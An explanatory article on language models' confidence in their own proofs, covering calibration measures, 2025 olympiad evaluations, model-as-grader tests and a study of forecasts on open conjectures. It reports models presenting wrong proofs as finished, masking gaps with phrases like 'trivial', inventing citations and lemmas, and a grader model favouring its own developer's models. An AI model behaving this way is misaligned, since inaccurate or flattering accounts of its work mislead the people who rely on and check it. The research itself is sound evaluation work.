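# Language models' confidence in the correctness of their own mathematical proofs

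## What it means for a model to be confident in a proof

Large language models can write mathematical proofs, and people now use them on problems ranging from school olympiad questions to open research questions. Each proof comes with some signal of how likely it is to be correct. The model may present its argument as finished, state a probability, grade its own work, or run its own checks on the argument. Readers who can't check the mathematics themselves, or who have more proofs than they have time to check, must rely on that signal. Its reliability is an empirical question, but stating that question precisely requires some definitions.

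### Proofs and final answers

A proof starts from axioms or known results and reaches the claim through a sequence of statements that each follow from earlier ones. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, cite the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's criterion that considering each step should be enough to convince a relevant expert of the conclusion. Mathematicians try to meet this criterion in journal proofs, which mix prose with symbols and leave many small inferences to the reader. A formal proof spells out every inference. As *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) defines it, such a proof is a finite list of statements written in a formal language. Every statement must either be an axiom or assumption or follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the whole proof. Lean is a widely used language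 for writing such proofs.

Strictly speaking, an argument with a real error is not a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson borrow the term "simil-proof" from the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli for an argument that looks like a proof and has no obvious errors but may still be fallacious. Researchers who study language models mostly ignore the distinction and refer to correct and incorrect proofs.

DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, give a small example of an incorrect proof that there is no largest prime number. Suppose there were a largest prime, N. Let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M, therefore M is prime. But M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. The theorem is true and most of the argument is Euclid's, but M need not be prime just because no number from 2 to N divides it. With N = 5, for example,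 M is 121, which equals 11 × 11. The proof can be repaired by saying instead that M must have some prime factor, and that this factor must be larger than N. Without this repair, the contradiction rests on a bad inference and the argument establishes nothing. An error in a side remark would not invalidate the proof, but an error in a step that the conclusion depends on does, even when the conclusion is true.

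DeDeo and Duede point out that a correct Lean proof of the same theorem would not show whether this particular reasoning works either. It would show only that there is no largest prime, which nobody doubted. Formal proofs can also fail on statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original one. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about primes, in the proof language Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was faulty and no number satisfied it, so the theorem that the computer had checked did not apply to any actual primes.

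Measuring confidence requires a yes-or-no verdict on whether each proof is correct, which studies get from human experts, another model or Lean. Their verdicts can differ, so it matters which of them a study used. Weatherall and Wolfson raise a separate question about what proofs are for. They doubt that formal correctness is what gives a proof its value, and point to failed proofs that taught mathematicians a great deal.

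A final answer is only the number or expression at the end of a solution. Final-answer benchmarks, such as those built on the American high-school contest AIME, compare it with a key and ignore the rest. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) object in *Proof or Bluff?* that such tests do not penalize flawed reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) measured the problem by having people judge the arguments behind the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be right, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between correct answers and correct reasoning, and reports that in its own tests the gap shrinks for the largest and best models.

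The gap between correct answers and valid proofs persists on hard material. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, asked GPT-5.5 to prove 398 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers. An automatic judge accepted a proof for 18.1% of them in at least one of five runs. The same model scores 100% on AIME 2026, which grades only final answers. Research theorems are also harder than contest problems, so the need for a proof explains only part of the difference.

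### What training on final answers rewards

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the usual version for mathematics, in which the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. A prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to put its reasoning in one marked block and the bare answer in another. The scoring program extracts the answer and compares it with the known value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this procedure simple but brittle, since a right answer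 in the wrong format can fail.

This scheme gives full marks to an argument with two errors that cancel and none to a careful argument with an arithmetic slip in its last line. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call the reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning and add that it cannot apply to most theorem proving, where there is no number to compare. The training also leaves models with habits such as boxing a single answer. On one problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Petrov and colleagues found that the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed only the number 2.

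Some developers score intermediate steps, and Shao and colleagues trained their model on grades for whole proofs, so final-answer training is only part of how current models are trained. Still, it explains why models could develop fluent, confident working without matching pressure for that working to be valid.

### The forms that confidence takes

A model signals confidence most plainly by presenting its argument as a complete proof, opening with "Proof" and closing with the customary box. In 2025, the models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always claimed success in this way. If the argument has an error or a gap, this presentation is a false claim of proof. A model can instead abstain by reporting that it has no proof or only part of one.

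Stated confidence is a probability that the model expresses in words or numbers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical template, which gives the model the question and the model's own full response and requires a number from 0 to 100 for how confident it is that the proposed answer is correct.

In a self-assessment, a model grades its own proof. Shao and colleagues have their model write an analysis after each proof and score the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap.

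Another way to measure confidence is to check the proof repeatedly, which doesn't require the model to state a number. A verifier, which is a model that judges written proofs, reads the proof many times, and the number of times it finds no errors serves as the confidence. The verifier can be the same model that wrote the proof or a different one. Shao and colleagues' most compute-intensive search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks.

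A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns each a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and taking their geometric mean instead removes the penalty on long texts. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that requires no extra computation. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) explain in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that this number measures how expected the words are rather than confidence that the answer is correct, because an answer can be the fully expected ending of a mistaken argument.

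Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used token probabilities more directly. They showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to the token "True", which is called P(True). These signals can disagree, so a model may present a proof as finished but, if asked, give it a 40% chance of being correct.

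### Before the attempt, after it, and step by step

The question "Can I solve this?" comes up before any proof exists. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open conjectures in geometric analysis, and recorded a probability of success for each before the attempts began. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the same kind of probability for ordinary questions, and called it P(IK), for "I know". They describe it as a question about the model, but caution that a model could do well on it by learning how hard questions are in general, without learning anything about itself.

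The question "Is this proof right?" is about a finished text that anyone could assess, and Kadavath and colleagues class it as a question about the world. A model has less of an advantage in answering it than one might expect from having written the proof. In their set-up, the model could not distinguish its own words from words somebody else had supplied, and models tended to find their own samples more plausible.

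A model's confidence can concern a single step of a proof rather than the whole. The verifier used in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) returns the number of the first step with an error, or −1 if it finds none. Combining confidence in each step into confidence in the whole proof, for instance by multiplying the steps' probabilities, is harder than it looks.

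Good answers to these questions can differ widely for the same problem. A model might reasonably give itself a 10% chance of settling a conjecture, then find a counterexample that takes two lines to check and be 99% confident in it. Every written step of a proof can be valid and the proof can still fail because it omits a case. As the argument about primes shows, one can also be certain that a theorem is true and equally certain that a proof of it is wrong.

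### What a probability can mean here

A proof is either right or wrong, with no chance involved, and standard probability theory has no place for doubt about such things. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner whose beliefs respect basic logical constraints must give every theorem probability 1 at once, however long its shortest proof, and so cannot be uncertain about logical facts. Mathematicians and models have limited time, so their confidence in a proof needs a different account.

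*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposes a standard based on frequency for the probabilities a method assigns to mathematical sentences. If the truth values in a long sequence of similar sentences look like tosses of a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability *p*, a good method with too little time to work out each sentence should assign probabilities that approach *p*. The test is named after Benford's law, which predicts that about 30% of the powers of 2 begin with the digit 1. Someone who has not computed a particular power should therefore give 30% probability to the claim that it begins with 1, although the digit is already fixed. *Logical Induction* (2016) later built an algorithm with this property, among others, by treating probabilities as prices and requiring that no quickly computable trading strategy with limited risk could make unlimited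 profits from them.

For a proof, a confidence of 70% means that about 70% of the proofs that look like this one to the same judge are correct. Fang and colleagues' data provide an example. Their verifier read each solution to a textbook exercise eight times, and mathematicians who could not see the verifier's results then graded a sample of 600. The mathematicians accepted 91.3% of the solutions with eight clean readings, 68.4% of those with seven, 22.1% of those with one to six, and 2.8% of those with none. The 68.4% is the share of solutions in the seven-reading group that are correct, not how much of each solution is correct.

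The figure therefore depends on which group the proof is placed in. If we know only which model wrote a proof and which problem set it came from, we start from the base rate, the share of that model's proofs on that set that are correct. Further evidence places the proof in a narrower group with a different share of correct proofs. Fang and colleagues' figures come from university textbook exercises and a verifier that had a reference solution, so they may not hold when eight readings find no error in an attempted proof of an open problem.

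### Calibration and discrimination

Let *pᵢ* be the confidence in proof *i*, let *yᵢ* be 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not, and let *N* be the number of proofs. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the proofs with that confidence is correct. Few proofs receive exactly the same number, so researchers sort them into bins *B₁, …, B_K* of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence, conf(*B_k*), with the share of its proofs that are correct, acc(*B_k*). Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

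$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps first, which makes large ones count for more:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

Both depend on the choice of bins, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Khaitan and colleagues use five fixed bands from 0.5 upwards, the highest of which held only one problem.

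The Brier score avoids bins and averages the squared error of each individual confidence:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct proofs higher confidence than incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct proof has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. With *n₊* correct and *n₋* incorrect proofs,

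$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

Suppose a model writes ten proofs, three of them correct, and gives each one 90% confidence. The three correct proofs each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and the seven incorrect ones each contribute 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 5.7 and a score of 0.57. All ten fall into one bin, with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.3, so ECE is 0.60. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect proof is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. If the model gives each proof 30% confidence instead, the Brier score drops to 0.21 and ECE to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5 and the confidences still don't help a reader find the three correct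 proofs. The last row below shows the opposite case, with a separate bin for each of its two confidence levels.

| Confidence in the ten proofs | Brier | ECE | RMS error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 30% for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the three correct, 85% for the seven incorrect | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1 |

In the last row the numbers are terrible as probabilities, and yet they pick out the good proofs without a mistake.

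Yang and colleagues' tests produced a real case like the 30% row. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its "high" effort setting had an RMS calibration error of 1.7%, compared with 19.1% for GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting. But the judge accepted only 2.0% of the Opus proofs, so a model that assigned about 2% confidence to every proof would have scored just as well. Yang and colleagues say that the low error does not show that the model can identify its rare accepted proofs.

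Bad calibration is the easier fault to fix. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a hard set of arithmetic word problems. It got 35% of the final answers right, and the average probability of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.62. They then used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy on examples with known results, and ECE fell to 0.06. Such a curve can change or merge confidence levels but can't reverse their order, so it could not help a reader pick out the three good proofs from ten that all carry 90% confidence. The curve also depends on the problems used to fit it. When Ma and colleagues applied the curve from the hard set to an easier one, ECE on the easier set rose by 0.19.

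## Olympiad proofs graded by experts in 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives high-school students six problems over two days, all of which require proofs. Contestants qualify through easier contests such as the AIME, on which the best language models of early 2025 already matched top human participants. Petrov and colleagues gave the 2025 USAMO problems to six reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, and later tested five more. All eleven models are long out of date, but their results still matter because most of the proofs were wrong, which gave expert judges many chances to see how a model presents an incorrect one.

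Each model attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The models were told to show every step of the proof and warned that human judges would grade the answer on correctness and deduct marks for skipped steps. The four judges had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem and practised on three problems from 2024. Two judges then marked each solution independently out of seven, with credit for partial progress. They saw the finished solutions but not the reasoning the models had produced beforehand. They also did not know which model had written each solution, although the five late additions were not fully anonymous.

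The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 points out of 42 over four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0, and most of these points came from the two easiest problems. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less (under 5%). Only one of their 168 solutions, an attempt at Problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3, earned full marks.

Yet Petrov and colleagues report that the models "almost always claimed to have solved the problems". The exceptions they name are two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. They give no full count, but if these were the only two, the models claimed a solution in more than 99% of attempts.

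### A gap behind "continuing this logic"

Problem 2 shows how hard it can be to spot a false claim of proof. It concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. The task is to prove that *P* has a non-real root if, for some fixed *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one zero coefficient.

A natural approach is to assume that all the roots are real and look for a divisor of degree *k* with no zero coefficient, which would be a contradiction. Any *k* of the roots determine a divisor. Apart from their signs, its coefficients are 1 and the sums *σ₁*, …, *σₖ*, where *σ₁* adds up the chosen roots, *σ₂* adds up the products of all pairs of them, and so on. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 fixed all but one of the *k* roots and varied the last one, *r*. If *Tⱼ* stands for the same sums taken over the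 fixed roots alone, then

$$\sigma_j = T_j + r\,T_{j-1}$$

At least two roots can serve as *r*. If two of them make *σⱼ* zero for the same *j*, subtracting one equation from the other gives *Tⱼ₋₁* = 0. So far the argument is correct. The solution then asserts that by "continuing this logic" every *T* would have to be zero, which is impossible because *T₀* is 1. It concludes that some choice of *r* always leaves all the coefficients nonzero.

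But the two choices of *r* need not fail at the same *j*. Let *k* be 3, and let *P* have the roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3. With 1 and 2 fixed, choosing −3 makes *σ₁* zero and choosing −2/3 makes *σ₂* zero. Both choices therefore fail without a contradiction. The theorem still holds for this polynomial, since the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give a divisor with no zero coefficient, but Claude's argument doesn't lead to it. Petrov and colleagues classify this as a logical error, because the solution proves a claim for one index and then applies it to all of them.

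A correct proof can use the same formula. Leaving out each of *k* + 1 roots in turn gives *k* + 1 divisors of degree *k*. The first and last coefficients are never zero, so each divisor's zero must be in one of the *k* − 1 places between them, and two divisors must have a zero in the same place. Subtracting as before shows that *Tⱼ₋₁* and *Tⱼ* are both zero, but a polynomial whose roots are all real and nonzero cannot have two neighbouring zero coefficients. Claude's solution has the words "continuing this logic" in place of this counting argument, though the algebra before those words is correct. Claude's four attempts at the problem averaged 0.5 points out of 7.

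### How wrong proofs read

The judges recorded the first point at which each solution failed and sorted these failures into four classes. Logic errors were the most common. The second class was unproven or false assumptions. In the geometry problem, for example, o3-mini assumed without saying so that a point lay outside a circle. The third class, which the judges labeled "creativity", was strategies that could never have worked. On Problem 3, for example, most models argued that Bob wins a game in which Alice has a winning strategy. The fourth class was errors in algebra and arithmetic. The models were generally strong here, though the original DeepSeek-R1 was weaker than the others. On Problem 5 it computed a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016, and so wrongly ruled out one of the answers.

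Wrong steps often came with language that discouraged checking. OpenAI's o3-mini frequently called essential steps "trivial" and skipped them, although the prompt had told it not to. Other solutions generalised from a few cases. On Problem 2, Google's Flash-Thinking assumed that all the roots of *P* are real and then set them equal to 1, 2, …, *n*. With these roots no coefficient is zero, because sums of products of positive numbers are positive. The solution called this a contradiction and declared the theorem proved, but it had dealt with only one of the infinitely many polynomials that *P* could be.

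Gemini 2.5 Pro invented citations, especially on problems where it was failing. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cite works that Petrov and colleagues could not find. In that problem, *n* people share cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each person can divide the circle into *n* groups of consecutive cupcakes, each of which would satisfy that person, and the task is to prove that everyone can receive a satisfactory share. In place of the entire proof, one of Gemini's solutions cites a "Fair Partition Lemma" from a supposed paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma restates the problem in vector notation but drops the condition that the groups be consecutive, which makes it a stronger claim than the one to be proved.

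Clear writing did not indicate correctness either. Petrov and colleagues single out o3-mini and o1-pro for well-organised solutions, but the two models scored 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42.

It is hard to tell whether some solutions claim success or admit failure. In its attempt at the cupcake problem, Flash-Thinking abandoned one method after another and wrote that "further investigation is needed to construct the correct argument". It then ended with "The final answer is Yes", although the problem has no yes-or-no question. Petrov and colleagues don't describe a rule for classifying such cases, which is another reason to treat "almost always" as an impression rather than a measurement.

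### Models as graders of the same proofs

Human grading is slow, so Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could do it. They gave o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 the marking scheme for each problem, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. The table shows the average totals these graders gave to the four models that human judges scored highest and to the other seven.

| Average total out of 42 | Human judges | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
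|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four highest-scoring models | 10.0 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Other seven models | 1.5 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 16.2 |

Both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave scores that were far too high and barely separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. The highest total that o3-mini awarded, 23.8, went to QwQ, whose solutions had earned 1.2 from the human judges. The 19.5 points that o3-mini gave its own solutions were about 22 times the 0.9 that the human judges gave them. Claude 3.7 gave its own solutions 18.4 points, compared with 1.5 from the human judges.

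The grades from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but it favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI. For example, it gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the human graders gave it 1.2. Petrov and colleagues estimated that o4-mini awarded OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than the others, and concluded that it could not serve as the only grader.

Two of the models also gave high marks to bad proofs when they were asked only to grade them and were given a correct solution. These results suggest that the false claims of proof were more than a habit in how the models present their answers.

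### Whether the models were overconfident

Petrov and colleagues contrast the models with human contestants, who, they say, "have a clear sense of whether they solved a problem correctly". This is plausible, but they offer no data or citation for it. Testing it would require asking contestants to predict their marks before seeing them. The study shows that models claimed success when they had failed, but without such predictions it cannot show how much worse they are than people at recognising failure.

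The prompt required a complete proof and didn't mention the option of admitting failure, so a model with serious doubts could have followed the instructions and written the same text as a confident one. The judges didn't see the reasoning that came before each proof, so they would have missed any doubts expressed there. Nobody asked the models for a probability either, so we can't tell from the study whether their stated confidence would have been calibrated, or whether it would have been higher for the few good proofs than for the rest.

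Because nearly every solution claimed success, the claim does little to distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones, and its AUROC must have been close to 0.5. A reader in 2025 would have done better to ignore it and rely on the base rate. The eleven models averaged 4.6 points out of 42, or 11%.

### A prompt that invited doubt

Some of the same researchers ran a similar test on the IMO in July 2025, reported in *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). This time they told the models to say clearly when they were not sure of a step or could not prove an intermediate result, calling it "much preferable to indicate your uncertainty rather than making incorrect statements". The prompt also put some pressure in the other direction by warning that judges would lower the grade for any step without a proper explanation.

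Each of the six models tested produced four answers per problem. For each answer, the model wrote 32 proofs, compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. Two human judges graded each answer.

| Model | Average score out of 42, IMO 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 |
| o3 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.9 |

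A human contestant needed 19 points for a bronze medal. One judge also looked briefly at a sample of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament. If that is roughly right, the models could often pick out their better proofs, even though their prose gave little sign of this ability. The judge noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the tournament did not simply reward good style. This evidence is informal, however, and choosing the better of two proofs is easier than deciding whether either is correct.

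Balunovic and colleagues do not report how often the models admitted doubt when the prompt invited them to. Comparing their results with the USAMO results could not isolate the effect of the prompt, because the problems and selection method also differed, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 had not taken the earlier test. At least one published example shows that the instruction could fail. IMO Problem 1 asks how many of the *n* lines that cover a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to either axis or to the line *x* + *y* = 0. A solution by o4-mini reaches the correct answer, 0, 1 or 3. Its argument relies on the claim, introduced with "one checks easily", that the non-sunny lines should all be horizontal, since no other arrangement covers more points. That would leave a smaller triangle for the sunny lines to cover.

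The judge's comment on this step ends with "no". Other arrangements leave sets of points with other shapes, which a proof also has to deal with. The prompt had asked models to flag this kind of step, but the solution ends with "This completes the proof". It received 2 points out of 7, one for the answer and one for a later argument about points on the edge of the triangle.

Similar wording also appears in correct work. In its solution to Problem 3, which is about functions on the positive integers, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "it can be checked case by case" that an example function has the required property. The function does have it, and the solution received full marks. A reader who can't do the checking can't tell that this phrase is harmless while the one in o4-mini's proof hides a fatal gap.

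Gemini invented theorems less often than it had on the USAMO, but it still invented some. The models also showed fewer of the formatting habits left over from final-answer training, such as boxing a whole proof.

### "No answer" on Problem 6

In the same month, by contrast, an experimental OpenAI model returned "no answer" on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, a very hard combinatorics question. OpenAI reported that the model solved the other five problems, for a score of 35 out of 42.

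Its makers, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed the episode in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Hsu said they had put a lot of computing power into Problem 6. She found it somewhat disappointing to get nothing back, but good that the model admitted it had no solution instead of making one up. Brown recalled that mathematicians and computer scientists mainly complained that earlier reasoning models produced a convincing wrong answer when they didn't know the right one. They then had to check it for errors as small as a reversed inequality. He said the new model admits when it doesn't know, "at least more frequently".

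Brown also described a Stanford mathematics professor who had been sending him the same hard problem with each new reasoning model and had found every answer wrong. The experimental model could not solve it either, but it responded that it couldn't.

On the six IMO problems, the model's claims matched the graders' verdicts. It claimed five proofs, and three former IMO medalists unanimously judged each of them correct. OpenAI hired these graders itself, whereas the IMO's president confirmed the result of Google DeepMind, which also scored 35 (Dawn, 2025). A bigger weakness is that the IMO evidence on abstention comes from only one problem, the one the model failed to solve. A model that abstained on only one failure in five would still produce this result 20% of the time. The professor's problem adds another case, but Brown chose to mention it and gave no figures for how often the model still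 presented wrong answers as right. The phrase "at least more frequently" suggests it sometimes did.

It is also unclear what produced the "no answer". The system ran many lines of reasoning in parallel, and the team declined to explain its methods in detail. The model may have judged its own attempt inadequate, or a separate selection procedure may have rejected every candidate. Either would be useful to a mathematician, but only the first would show that a model can recognise failure in its own proof without outside help.

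Brown said that he couldn't follow the mathematics himself but could tell from the model's working how confident it was. It wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it was not. Hsu added that the team often saw "seems hard" on Problem 6. The USAMO judges chose to read only finished solutions. If the models of early 2025 expressed doubts in a similar way while working, those doubts no longer appeared in the proofs the judges read.

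### Perfect scores in 2026

Models have since surpassed the 2025 scores. At the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei's system Celia also got a perfect score. The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and RedNote submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

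RedNote's score came from a larger system, not from a model writing a single proof. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that the company built software around a version of the model, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Nvidia's Nemotron system, which also searched through many candidate proofs, won an official gold medal with 30 points, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

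General-purpose models can now solve the whole exam too. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models on the same six problems. A complete argument earned 7 points, and an argument with any essential step unproved earned 0. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in Anthropic's coding software and in AutoFyn, a system the researchers used with every model. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in their eighteen runs across the two set-ups.

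Success on this scale makes olympiads a poor test of confidence. A model that solves every problem can claim success every time and be right, even if it can't recognise a bad proof. The unconditional claims that were nearly always false in early 2025 would be perfectly calibrated at the 2026 IMO. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that they have retired MathArena's competition tests, including one based on the 2026 USAMO, because models had saturated them and might have seen the problems in training. To test whether models know when they have failed, researchers now need problems that the models can't solve.

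## Stated probabilities compared with success rates

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 compared models' stated confidence with their results in research mathematics, where models still fail to solve many problems. Khaitan and colleagues had a model forecast its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures before it started work on them. Yang and colleagues had models state their confidence that a proof was correct while they were writing it.

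### One hundred open conjectures

On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Khaitan and colleagues had asked for 50 little-known conjectures and 50 that specialists would recognise. They had told the model to include only those for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of finding a complete proof or a counterexample in one or two focused sessions. It then gave each conjecture a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99.

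Until 1 September, instances of the same model family worked on all 100 conjectures. They could search the literature, run calculations, keep files and work in parallel as researchers and reviewers. For each conjecture, they found the exact statement, looked for counterexamples, tried to prove it and recorded the smallest remaining obstacle. A claimed solution counted only after a separate instance had checked it. The solutions were later checked in Lean too, although some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts.

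Thirteen entries had to be removed from the list. Eight were already settled when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of these while compiling the list, and other people had published solutions to the remaining six. It correctly identified three of the eight as settled and gave each 99%. It wrongly listed the other five as open and gave them between 50% and 65%. Three more entries did not pose a clear true-or-false question.

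The last two, labeled L2 and L30, are odder cases, because the model solved them only as misworded. L2 concerns a strictly convex function *f* of two variables. Let *w* be the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives, raised to a power *a*. The conjecture, as written, was that if *w* satisfies a certain differential equation and a completeness condition holds, then *f* must be quadratic for every *a* outside the interval from −2/3 to −1/3. But when *a* is 0, *w* equals 1 everywhere and the equation holds for any *f* at all. The model offered

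$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2) + x^4,$$

which is not quadratic. This refutes the written statement and leaves the intended question, about nonzero *a*, untouched. For L30, the written version left out a requirement that certain generalised surfaces carry whole-number weights, and the model built its counterexample from a stack of parallel planes with fractional ones.

The model solved nine of the 87 remaining conjectures. People solved three others after the forecasts, and these count as failures for the model. The other 75 stayed open.

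| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Expected solutions | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 11.8 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12.3 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 6.6 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 53.7 | 9 | 10.3% |

The model was overconfident in every band, so its expected calibration error of 0.513 equals the gap between its average forecast and its success rate. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and always answered 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. The model was still overconfident when the excluded entries were counted. It solved 13 of all 100 entries, and its average forecast was 62.4%.

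### Why the forecasts were so high

Part of the excess may come from the request, which required the model to supply 100 conjectures that it rated at 50% or more. If only 30 met that standard, the model could complete the list only by inflating its ratings of the other 70. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts are between 50% and 59%, just above the minimum, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

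Choosing problems by their forecasts also favours overestimates. If the model's forecasts across the whole field were noisy but right on average, the conjectures rated above 50% would include many that it had overrated and leave out those it had underrated. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would not have this problem, because 60% of the conjectures rated at 60% would be solved whichever ones the model picked. The miscalibration above 50% is therefore real, but the study doesn't show how the model would rate a typical conjecture. It might give most of them a suitably low probability.

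Khaitan and colleagues report that, in the high forecasts that failed, the model's confidence repeatedly "mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof". The model gave 85% to a conjecture about the index of a catenoid (a surface shaped like a flared tube) in hyperbolic space. It reduced the problem to finding the signs of two explicit quantities, but could not establish them. Its 90% conjecture, also about the index of a minimal surface, came down to a family of inequalities that it couldn't prove. In both cases the model had found a sensible approach, and its forecast seems to have reflected the quality of that approach more than the difficulty of the remaining steps. Mathematicians make this mistake too, and Khaitan and colleagues remark that people in the field often spend years on problems with no end in sight. The study has no human forecasts to compare with the model's.

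The model also made all its forecasts before the campaign, so it had no feedback to learn from. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had earlier found that feedback helped some models and not others. Each model could accept or decline nine coding jobs in turn, chosen so that it could do half of them, and it earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, although half of the outcomes it had seen were failures. Feedback during the campaign might therefore have narrowed the 51-point gap in geometric analysis without closing it.

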